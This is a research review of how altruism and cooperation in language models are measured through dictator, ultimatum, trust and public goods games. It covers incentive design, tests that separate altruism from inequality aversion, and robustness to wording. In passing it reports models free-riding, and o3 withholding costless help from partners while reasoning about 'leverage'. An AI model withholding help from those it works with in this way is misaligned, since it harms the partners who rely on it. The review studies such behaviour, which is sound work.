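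Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate division. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when a model made them, and the drop was larger for divisions that favoured the person who had delegated. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving £4 scored 0.21 lower. People don't seem to think delegation excuses selfishness. But the equal split also scored about 0.20 lower, so participants may partly have disapproved of letting a model decide at all.

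In a second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Participants found rejection about as appropriate when a model did it on a person's behalf as when the person did it. They were apparently willing to let a model give up its user's money to punish an unfair offer.

These participants were judging as bystanders, and users may be less keen on an equal split when their own money is at stake. A delegate that shares equally is following a norm that many people endorse, but it isn't being altruistic, because its user is the one who gives up the money.

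### What changes when the stakes change

If incentives affect models as they affect people, changing the incentive should change a model's behaviour. Four sets of experiments have tested this, with very different results.

Belotti and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Accuracy averaged 68.1% when the researchers told the models they would not be paid and 68.6% when they promised $0.50 per correct answer. When the researchers also told the models that they were human participants, accuracy was 68.6% both with and without payment. It was 68.5% with a neutral prompt. Differences for individual models and tasks were mostly within two answers out of 20 and followed no pattern.

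Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that models have no "effort margin", meaning that a model can't try harder because its architecture fixes the computation. That seems too strong for models that can write out more or less working before they answer. But this experiment left little room for models to vary their working, because the researchers set adjustable reasoning to "high" and capped the output at 2,048 tokens. Every prompt, paid or unpaid, also asked for answers that were as accurate as possible, so payment didn't change the goal. The result is good evidence that promised pay doesn't improve accuracy under these conditions, but weak evidence about whether a model would give away less when its own payoff is worth more.

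In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by one of ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in five languages, with each model playing a copy of itself. Under standard theory, this scaling should have no effect, because multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which move is best.

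Every model's cooperation rate changed, with a gap between its highest and lowest rates of 8.1 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.5 for Qwen3 235B, 19.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24.3 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 63.6 for Grok 4.20, which ranged from 27% to 91%. The theoretical prediction holds only if the player cares about nothing but the stated payoffs. A player might also place a fixed value k on cooperating. When the payoffs are multiplied by λ, defecting against a cooperator gains that player 2λ points, so in a single round it cooperates only if k is greater than 2λ, and its cooperation should fall as the stakes rise. Grok did the reverse, mostly defecting at tiny stakes and mostly cooperating at ordinary ones.

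The models' responses to their personas suggest a more ordinary explanation. Each prompt described the player as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

Han and colleagues don't identify a cause, but the models may have treated losses as gains. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both chose Option B, or 6 if both chose Option A. If they chose differently, the player who chose B received a penalty of 10 and the other received none. Option B is therefore the cooperative choice. If a model treats the same numbers as rewards, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but B becomes the selfish choice. A model that made this mistake while following a selfish persona would choose B and be counted as a cooperator.

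Penalties are easy to misread as gains. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, lists the same payoffs in the order that applies to gains but still labels Option A as defection. The Arabic and Chinese prompts in the later study describe penalties and then ask the player to maximise a reward. Some of the apparent sensitivity to stakes could therefore come from a change in how models read the numbers. Stating payoffs as gains and asking a few comprehension questions before the game would help to rule this out.

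In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models divide sums ranging from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India, in which people offered a smaller share in the ultimatum game as the stakes rose. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline. Its average offer was 2%, compared with 19% for people and 45% for GPT-5.1. Nine models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, though for three of them the effect was very small. Prior wealth had not significantly changed people's offers.

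Half of the models also gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, which makes little sense for a player protecting its income, since only an ultimatum offer can be rejected. The prompts may have encouraged models to play a character. They included an instruction to respond "as if you are human", a promise of cash in private after the session, and a reminder that the smallest offer would leave the proposer with the most money. The results show how models complete this story about a human playing for cash when the sums change, but they are weaker evidence about what a model does when it stands to lose something itself.

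Mikaelson and colleagues found a more orderly response to stakes using hypothetical gambles. As they raised a gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious. At the lowest stake, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the gamble's average value in exchange for a certain payout, and at the highest it would give up 24%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake.

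The researchers then gave the abstract tokens a stated consequence. More tokens would mean more graphics processors (GPUs) for the model or for another AI, stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful behaviour, or $10 per token for a human. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, eight of the nine, responded to at least one of these. Of the 42 comparisons that passed their quality checks, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Claude Opus 5 responded to GPUs and steering but not to money for a human, for whom it was already cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to the money.

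The results don't establish that Opus 5 cares about GPUs or that GPT-5.6 doesn't. People become more cautious when real stakes rise, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce that pattern without valuing the payoff. A sentence about consequences may also make a question look more serious. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore take no position on whether the models treated the stakes as real.

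A model that doesn't respond to higher stakes may still give its payoff a lot of weight. An agent that wants as many tokens as possible, and values each one equally, would make the same choices whether a token was worth a cent or a thousand dollars. The inequality-aversion model described earlier also predicts the same giving at any stake, because multiplying both players' payoffs by ten multiplies the utility of every option by ten and leaves their ranking unchanged. GPT-5.6's behaviour fits an agent like this, but it also fits one that calculates averages by habit or one that doesn't believe the promise.

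A better way to test whether a payoff matters to an agent in a dictator game is to keep the amounts the same and vary what the agent can use its share for. An agent that weighs its own payoff should give less when it can use the tokens it keeps on its next task than when they expire unused. This test can show how the agent's choices depend on the described consequences, but not whether the agent feels anything about them.

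### What to pay, what to carry out and what to report

For a study that will be repeated on many models, a reasonable default is a small sum of real money, with a stated use for both the share the agent gives away and the share it keeps. The researcher might tell the agent that the first will go to a named charity and the second will buy compute for its later runs. The prompt should state payoffs as gains, in whole numbers, and allow a gift of zero. If the study is about agents acting for users, the kept share should go to a user, and the researcher should report the result as generosity with someone else's money.

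The researcher should then do exactly what the prompt promised. If the prompt discloses the odds, it is often enough to pay out on a random selection of runs. With 1,000 runs at $10 each, paying one in 100 reduces the cost from $10,000 to about $100. Keeping the promise won't change answers already given, but it makes the description of the gift true. It may also matter for later versions, whose training data could include reports of whether experimenters kept their word. If there is no money to pay, the prompt should call the payoffs hypothetical.

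Alongside the main condition, the researcher should run a hypothetical version with otherwise identical wording, one in which the share the agent keeps has no use, and one with all payoffs multiplied by ten. The report should give the results for each condition separately. It should also state the exact wording of the promise made to the agent, who received each share, how much the researcher actually paid, and in how many replies the agent refused the payment or questioned whether it was real. If giving is the same in all four conditions, the researcher can report that the incentive made no detectable difference, but should not describe the gifts as costly to the agent only because there was a payment.

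## Choosing games that separate altruism from other motives

A model that gives a stranger 40 of 100 tokens might put weight on the stranger's payoff, dislike unequal outcomes, split things roughly in half out of habit, or produce 40 because it looks like a reasonable number. One dictator game can't distinguish these explanations. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) point out that telling a language model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 could reproduce people's gifts in a $20 dictator game, but the same instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" can apply to both games. They wanted to build agents that predict people's behaviour, but the same problem arises when interpreting a model's gifts, because different rules can produce the same gift in one game. Researchers therefore need sets of games in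 which altruism and the other explanations predict different choices.

### Taking away the power to reject

The simplest pair is an ultimatum game and a dictator game with the same sum, recipient and wording. Suppose a model offers $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game and gives $1 in the dictator game. Only the ultimatum recipient can reject the offer, so the extra $3 is probably meant to avoid rejection. Altruism or a norm of sharing could explain the remaining $1. If a model gives more in the dictator game, as half of the models did in Polachek and colleagues' study, none of these motives explains the difference, and the researcher should check whether the model has understood the rules.

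The same subtraction works for the trust game. If the experimenter triples a dictator's gift, the gift has the same cost and benefit as money sent in a trust game, except that the recipient can't return any. If the model sends more in the trust game than it gives as dictator, the difference probably depends on what it expects to get back.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used only the ultimatum game from the first pair. They asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, usually 50 times for each combination of conditions. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. Araujo and Uhlig use the term "Altruistic Mode" for offers well above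 half.

Generous offers in an ultimatum game don't show that a model is altruistic. The models' most common justification for such offers was that they made rejection less likely. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, in order to "maximize the likelihood of having a non-zero distribution". Keeping $1 earns more on average than keeping $5 only if the responder is more than five times as likely to accept $9 as an even split, so this is poor advice, but poor advice about making money isn't evidence of altruism. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its offer, so a dictator game, in which the recipient can't reject the offer, would be better evidence.

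Offers also depended on whether the recipient was a person or an AI. When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered more to a person, by between 11 percentage points (GPT-5 mini) and 33 (Llama 3.2 3B). Gemma 3 27B offered a person 8 points less, and Llama 3.3 70B offered 22 points less. When Llama 3.3 was advising a person instead of playing for itself, it favoured human responders by 15 points.

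A model that offers people more than it offers other AIs in an ultimatum game may give people's payoffs more weight, or it may expect people to reject low offers, as they often do. The second explanation is plausible for GPT-5 mini. When asked for the smallest share it would accept as a responder, it named 0.2% on average, so if it expected other AIs to answer as it did, it had little reason to offer them much. A researcher could test which explanation is right by running dictator games with people and AIs as recipients, since recipients in those games can't reject an offer.

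### Changing the price of giving

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar the player gives up. *Giving According to GARP* (James Andreoni and John Miller, 2002) varied this rate by making tokens worth different amounts to the two players. Suppose a player has 100 tokens and earns one point for each token kept. Each token passed is worth 3 points to the recipient in one task and a third of a point in another. Four simple rules lead to four different pairs of choices. The brackets show the chooser's points, then the recipient's.

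| Rule | Passes when tokens are worth 3 | Passes when tokens are worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 (100, 0) | 0 (100, 0) |
| Equalise payoffs | 25 (75, 75) | 75 (25, 25) |
| Halve the tokens | 50 (50, 150) | 50 (50, 17) |
| Maximise the total | 100 (0, 300) | 0 (100, 0) |

When a token is worth the same to both players, a player who wants equal payoffs and a player who simply halves the tokens will both pass 50 out of 100, and every division gives the same total payoff. This matters for language models because many of them split evenly. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 99% of ordinary dictator games, which is consistent with either equalising payoffs or halving the tokens.

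A model that always passes half of its 100 tokens, whatever they are worth to the recipient, may be ignoring that value. It could also be maximising the product of the two payoffs, since (100 − x) · kx is highest at x = 50 for any k, where x is the number of tokens passed and k is the value of each to the recipient. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can give the recipient 100 points at the start and make each token worth one point to both players. A model that maximises the product then passes nothing, while one that halves tokens out of habit still passes 50.

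### Putting bounds on the weight given to others

Choices between two fixed outcomes can show roughly how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff. Let w be that weight, so that

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff

A selfish player has a w of 0, and one who counts both payoffs equally has a w of 1/2. Suppose a model chooses (6, 8), meaning 6 for itself and 8 for the recipient, over (10, 0). Then

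6(1 − w) + 8w > 10(1 − w)

which simplifies to 12w > 4, so w is above 1/3. If the same model refuses (6, 2) and takes (10, 0), then

6(1 − w) + 2w < 10(1 − w)

so 6w < 4 and w is below 2/3. In general, a player gives up c to provide the recipient with g only if w is above c/(c + g). Each further pair with a different ratio of cost to benefit narrows the range.

Two prices also don't identify a total-maximiser very precisely. An agent passes all 100 tokens when they are worth 3 if w is above 1/4, and none when they are worth 1/3 if w is below 3/4, so any w between 1/4 and 3/4 fits both choices.

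When helping is free, c is zero and any positive weight is enough. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents in that situation. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help anyway, and its written reasoning contained 373 instances of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate", although the task had no market. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly, but only 0.3% of its reasoning showed explicit withholding or bargaining, and the paper attributes the model's results to incompetence. An experimenter who measured only how much help each agent provided could have mistaken incompetence for unwillingness to help, or the reverse.

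These bounds assume that a model chooses consistently. In practice it might choose (6, 8) in 70% of runs. The researcher then has to estimate its preferences and error rate together, as a later section explains.

### What inequality aversion changes

The bounds also assume that the player cares about the recipient's payoff itself and not about the gap between the two payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt's model subtracts the gap times a weight from the player's own payoff, where the weight is a if the player is behind and b if the player is ahead. If a and b are both 0.6, (6, 8) is worth 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, (10, 0) is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and (6, 2) is worth 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. This player therefore prefers (6, 8) to (10, 0) and (10, 0) to (6, 2), as would someone with a w between 1/3 and 2/3, but does not value the recipient's payoff itself.

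To separate altruism from inequality aversion, the researcher needs a choice in which helping creates a gap between the players' earnings. A player with a w above 1/5 prefers (9, 14) to (10, 10). An inequality-averse player never does, because it means earning less and falling behind. When the choice is between (9, 9) and (10, 16), an inequality-averse player with an a above 1/6 gives up a point to remove the gap, which leaves the recipient 7 points worse off, while a player with any positive w takes (10, 16).

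Priced dictator games also help separate altruism from inequality aversion. If each token passed costs the giver one point and is worth k points to the recipient, passing it narrows the gap between their payoffs by 1 + k. An inequality-averse player therefore gives only if b is above 1/(1 + k), which is 1/4 when tokens are worth 3 points to the recipient, 1/2 when they are worth 1, and 3/4 when they are worth 1/3. The same thresholds apply to w. Above the threshold, a player with a constant w gives everything away, whereas an inequality-averse player stops when the payoffs are equal.

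### What repeated games add

A player's first move in a repeated game shows how it treats a partner with no track record, and later moves show how it responds to cooperation and defection. Before the last round, cooperation is weak evidence of altruism because it may also raise the player's own score. For example, a player might face a tit-for-tat partner, which starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant defection against this partner earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32, so a selfish player who knows its partner's strategy will cooperate until the last round.

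Models are easier to compare when their partners follow a fixed script. Otherwise, two models that use the same strategy could have different cooperation rates because they met different opponents. Scripts also rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour. If a model defects against a partner who always cooperates, it can't be retaliating. Reciprocity can't explain why a model cooperates to the end with a partner who always defects.

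Affonso's study is the largest to use this method. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which Affonso classes as cooperation games, and cost $1,950 to run. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, five times per combination. The other nine, all frontier models, played only scripted opponents, once per combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and grim trigger, which defects permanently once the other player defects. Affonso randomised the options' letter labels and their order, and used no system prompt.

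The average cooperation rate can hide unusual behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22.2% of rounds) than after its partner had cooperated (14.3%). Neither altruism nor self-interest obviously explains this, and a partner could exploit it by defecting. On its own, the model's average rate of 19.9% looks like ordinary selfishness with some noise.

Huynh and colleagues also went beyond averages, training classifiers on artificial games to recognise four strategies, including always cooperating and tit-for-tat. The classifiers can tell these two apart only if the partner sometimes defects, because both produce the same ten moves against a partner who always cooperates.

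Scripts control what the partner does but not how a model reacts to the prompt. The 2026 paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* found that changing a persona description from prose to a list or table, without changing its meaning, shifted payoffs and cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Is last-round cooperation a terminal value?

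Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds in Affonso's study, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 and similar Anthropic models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something they pursue for its own sake, and notes that they cited fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. He adds that they may instead not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

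A plainer explanation fits the number just as well. Suppose that in the last round Opus 4.6 kept to its usual cooperation rates, 92.8% after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. If a share p of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round, its last-round cooperation rate would be

0.928p + 0.045(1 − p)

This equals 56.9% when p is about 59%. That share is plausible, given that partners had cooperated in 469 (72%) of the 648 rounds that preceded a move by Opus 4.6.

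The table shows the same calculation for six models. Its last two columns show what share of partners would have had to cooperate in the previous round for reciprocity alone to produce the observed rate.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Round 9 | Round 10 | Share needed for round 9 | Share needed for round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 58% | 59% |
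| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 63% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 4.1% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 69% | No share is low enough |

For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the last round looks like any other late round. The bottom three models were probably responding to the end of the game. Their partners' behaviour would explain the last round only if partners had become far less cooperative between the eighth round and the ninth, which is unlikely. The comparison is rough. Each rate for Opus 4.6 comes from 72 games, which gives the last-round figure a margin of error of at least 11 points. The conditional rates also pool all rounds and different games, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be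 crowded, where neither choice is obviously generous.

If reciprocity is the right explanation, Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate depends on its partners' previous moves. The same behaviour would produce a rate of about 93% if the partners had all just cooperated and under 5% if they had all just defected. Self-interest alone still wouldn't explain this behaviour, because a model that returns cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma gives up 2 points that it can't recover. But the model might do so because it values the partner's payoff, follows a norm of returning favours, or copies the last move without considering that the game is about to end.

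*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* provides a more direct test, using 20-round games with scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Against them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games, Gemini 3 Flash in 55, and GPT-5.2 in none. Against extortionate partners, all three generally defected. Sonnet 4.6's last-round cooperation therefore depended heavily on how its partner had behaved, as reciprocity predicts.

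In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the researchers also asked the models before each round how likely the partner was to cooperate. In the last round, GPT-5.2 thought a partner with a good reputation and friendly expressions was likely to cooperate, but still defected every time. It was therefore not defecting to protect itself from an expected defection, which its choices alone could not have shown.

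Comparing the model's play against two scripted partners would test reciprocity further. One partner cooperates in all ten rounds, and the other defects only in round nine. A model that values the partner's payoff regardless of the partner's behaviour should cooperate with both in round ten, while a reciprocator should cooperate only with the first. Asking the model whether its partner can respond to the final move would show whether it has noticed that the game is ending.

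### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Several studies suggest that models become more selfish when they write out long reasoning before answering. Li and Shirado tested four pairs of models 100 times in each of several one-round games. The table shows the results without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
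|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model gave or cooperated less in every comparison, but most of these pairs are separate models whose training may differ in other ways. The clearest same-model comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cooperation barely changed when the researchers switched reasoning on.

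Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may have come from following that instruction, but probably not all of it, because cooperation also fell by 57.7% when GPT-4o only reconsidered its first answer.

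The two games together suggest that reasoning did more than reduce w, the weight on other people's payoffs. Giving is cheaper in the public goods game than in the dictator game, because a contributed dollar costs the giver only 50 cents and brings the other three players $1.50 in total. A player with a constant w who gives money away in the dictator game should therefore contribute in the public goods game. But o1 gave away 42% in the dictator game and contributed only 20% of the time in the public goods game. It may have disliked inequality and expected the others to contribute nothing, in which case contributing would have left it with less than they had. Or it may have recognised a textbook problem and given the standard answer, which is to contribute nothing.

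In repeated games of ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Li and Shirado found that o1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups by free-riding, but that groups earned less as the number of o1 players rose.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported a similar contrast in a 15-round public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. None of the four non-reasoning models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

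In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' data, by contrast, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. The sanctions also make it hard to interpret contributions as altruism, because a selfish player may contribute to earn rewards or avoid punishment. In one explanation they quote, Llama 3.3 70B justified contributing all 20 tokens partly by its own payoff and the rewards it might receive.

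Sanctions don't reliably help models cooperate. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game didn't increase cooperation at any model size. Some models punished cooperators. Where this was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it can't have begun as retaliation by free riders. The pattern varied with model size and wording, so the paper treats it as a finding that needs replication.

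Later comparisons haven't shown that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for V3. These were repeated games, in which cooperation can benefit the player who cooperates, so they don't contradict Li and Shirado's one-round results, but they do show that those results don't extend to every setting.

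Newer reasoning models also respond better to payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, three older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game, where cooperating is also the selfish choice. Three newer reasoning models always cooperated in that game, and they cooperated with generous partners in 91% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. With reasoning effort at its minimum, they defected only once in the harmony game, so the improvement may come from training as much as from reasoning before each answer.

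Models that answer without explicit reasoning can look extremely cooperative for reasons other than altruism. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in at least 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with explicit reasoning switched off, whether they saw no earlier rounds or 80. This constant rate could come from strong altruism or from a habit of picking the answer that sounds cooperative. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round, but 25% when it saw 80. Researchers comparing models should therefore show each of them the same number of past rounds.

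### A minimal battery

The following tasks are enough to separate the main explanations for generous behaviour. The repeated games should state the number of rounds.

| Task | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Payoff control task | Checks that the model takes the larger payoff when its choice affects nobody else |
| Dictator games in which a passed token is worth 3, 1 and 1/3 | Separate keeping everything, equalising payoffs, halving tokens and maximising the total |
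| Choices between (9, 14) and (10, 10), and between (9, 9) and (10, 16) | Separate weight on the recipient's payoff from dislike of gaps |
| Ultimatum game with the same sum as the ordinary dictator game, in both roles | Shows how much of an offer is insurance against rejection, and whether the model will pay to reject an unfair one |
| One-round prisoner's dilemma and harmony game, with a question about the partner's likely move | Check that cooperation depends on the payoffs, and separate generosity from expecting cooperation in return |
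| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma against four scripts: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and cooperate except in round nine | Shows the first move, the response to each kind of partner, and whether last-round cooperation depends on the partner's previous move |
| Ordinary dictator and ultimatum games with a human and then an AI recipient | Show whether generosity depends on who benefits, with and without the threat of rejection |

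The battery leaves out public goods games with sanctions and the investor's role in the trust game, because both make altruism harder to isolate. Sanctions can make contributing profitable, and risk and expected returns affect how much an investor sends. Both tasks are worth adding to study how a model will behave in a group or with a partner it has to rely on.

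## Testing whether results survive changes in wording, order and settings

Every task in such a battery can be presented in many ways. A dictator game can list the selfish option first or last, name the currency in full or abbreviate it, and ask for an answer at once or after written reasoning. If a model gives $4 in one version and nothing in another with the same content, we can't infer from either figure how generous it is. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a result comes from the game and how much from its presentation.

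### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of answers when a researcher gives the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. Lin applies both ideas to language models. A retest repeats the identical prompt at the same settings, while parallel forms differ in wording, option labels or format but not in meaning.

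A low temperature can make a model's answers highly repeatable under one wording (test-retest reliability) even when they don't agree across equivalent wordings (parallel-forms reliability). Suppose a model has a 52% chance of cooperating under one wording and a 48% chance under another. At a temperature of one, 100 runs of each would show a difference of roughly four points. At zero, the model always picks the likelier answer, so it cooperates in essentially every run under the first wording and in none under the second, a difference of about 100 points.

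In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models that ranked a set of options repeatedly were more consistent at a lower temperature. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap between their top-five lists was 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.81 at 1.0. But *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that consistency between runs supports conclusions only about one prompt and one model.

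Models differ greatly in how much changes in wording and settings affect their giving in the dictator game. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version ten times to eight models at a temperature of 1.0. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, also found that giving in dictator games depended on the model and the formulation of the prompt, with no clear pattern.

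### Changing one thing at a time

The most systematic test so far is SILICA, which Raad Bin Tareaf introduced in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He published his analysis plan in August 2026, about three hours before the first run. SILICA tests twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of one-round bargaining games, a game in which players request between 11 and 20 points, and a game in which 24 agents try to settle on a shared name. It also compares the models with people and alters payoffs to test for memorised results.

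Each test changes one feature of a fixed baseline. Some changes present the same information differently, for example by swapping the order of the two actions, writing a persona as a table instead of a sentence, or telling the game's history as a story. Others change what the agent is told or how it works, for example by giving it a selfish persona, renaming the actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", shortening its memory, or telling it to reason step by step.

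Changes in presentation significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), and changes in content or set-up did so in 56 of 111 (50%). Most comparisons were between 10 runs and 30 baseline runs, with a correction for the number of tests, so they could easily have missed moderate shifts. The 63 non-significant results for presentation therefore don't prove that it had no effect. Both percentages would have been lower if Bin Tareaf had not excluded comparisons in which every run gave the same result, such as when a model always cooperated before and after the change.

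Presentation rarely affected the results, but some of the effects were very large. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of prisoner's dilemma rounds at baseline. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions reduced its cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and reduced Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. A researcher who had listed the actions in the other order would have described Qwen3-14B as mostly uncooperative.

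The instruction to reason step by step had an even larger effect on Qwen3-8B, whose cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points from a baseline of 100%. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode throughout, so the baseline only shows how the model behaves without reasoning first.

Larger commercial models can be just as sensitive to layout. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They described the same persona, a strategic player who tries to maximise its payoff, in prose, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the prose. Changing the persona's format produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.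 Changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves usually shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by under 10 points.

Ye and colleagues don't explain why the persona's format mattered so much. Perhaps the instruction was ambiguous. Maximising a payoff over ten rounds can mean defecting throughout or building cooperation with a partner who returns it, and a small change in layout may switch a model from one interpretation to the other.

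### Steadier answers about risk

The Rethink Priorities benchmark gave more encouraging results. Mikaelson and colleagues asked fifteen OpenAI models, spanning five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, to choose between a sure number of tokens, ranging from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of winning 20. Each model faced every choice 50 times. They checked whether the sure amount a model considered equal in value to the gamble depended on the answer format, the order of the options, whether the model saw all eleven amounts together, and whether it explained its thinking before answering.

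Newer generations of models generally gave steadier answers, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed it. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones. A few smaller models didn't follow the trend, and Mikaelson and colleagues can't explain why.

They confusingly use "stability" to name measures of variation, so when they write that stability decreases across generations, they mean that the models became more stable. In one sentence, they describe Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than its competitors, although its figures show by far the most variation.

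Those figures come from a larger test of four 2026 models. The test added 37 rewritten prompts and 31 prompts with an extra sentence, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows variation in tokens, so higher numbers mean less stable answers. The first column of figures gives standard deviations, and the others give the largest differences between versions.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately | Answer format | Rewritten prompt | Extra sentence |
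|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |

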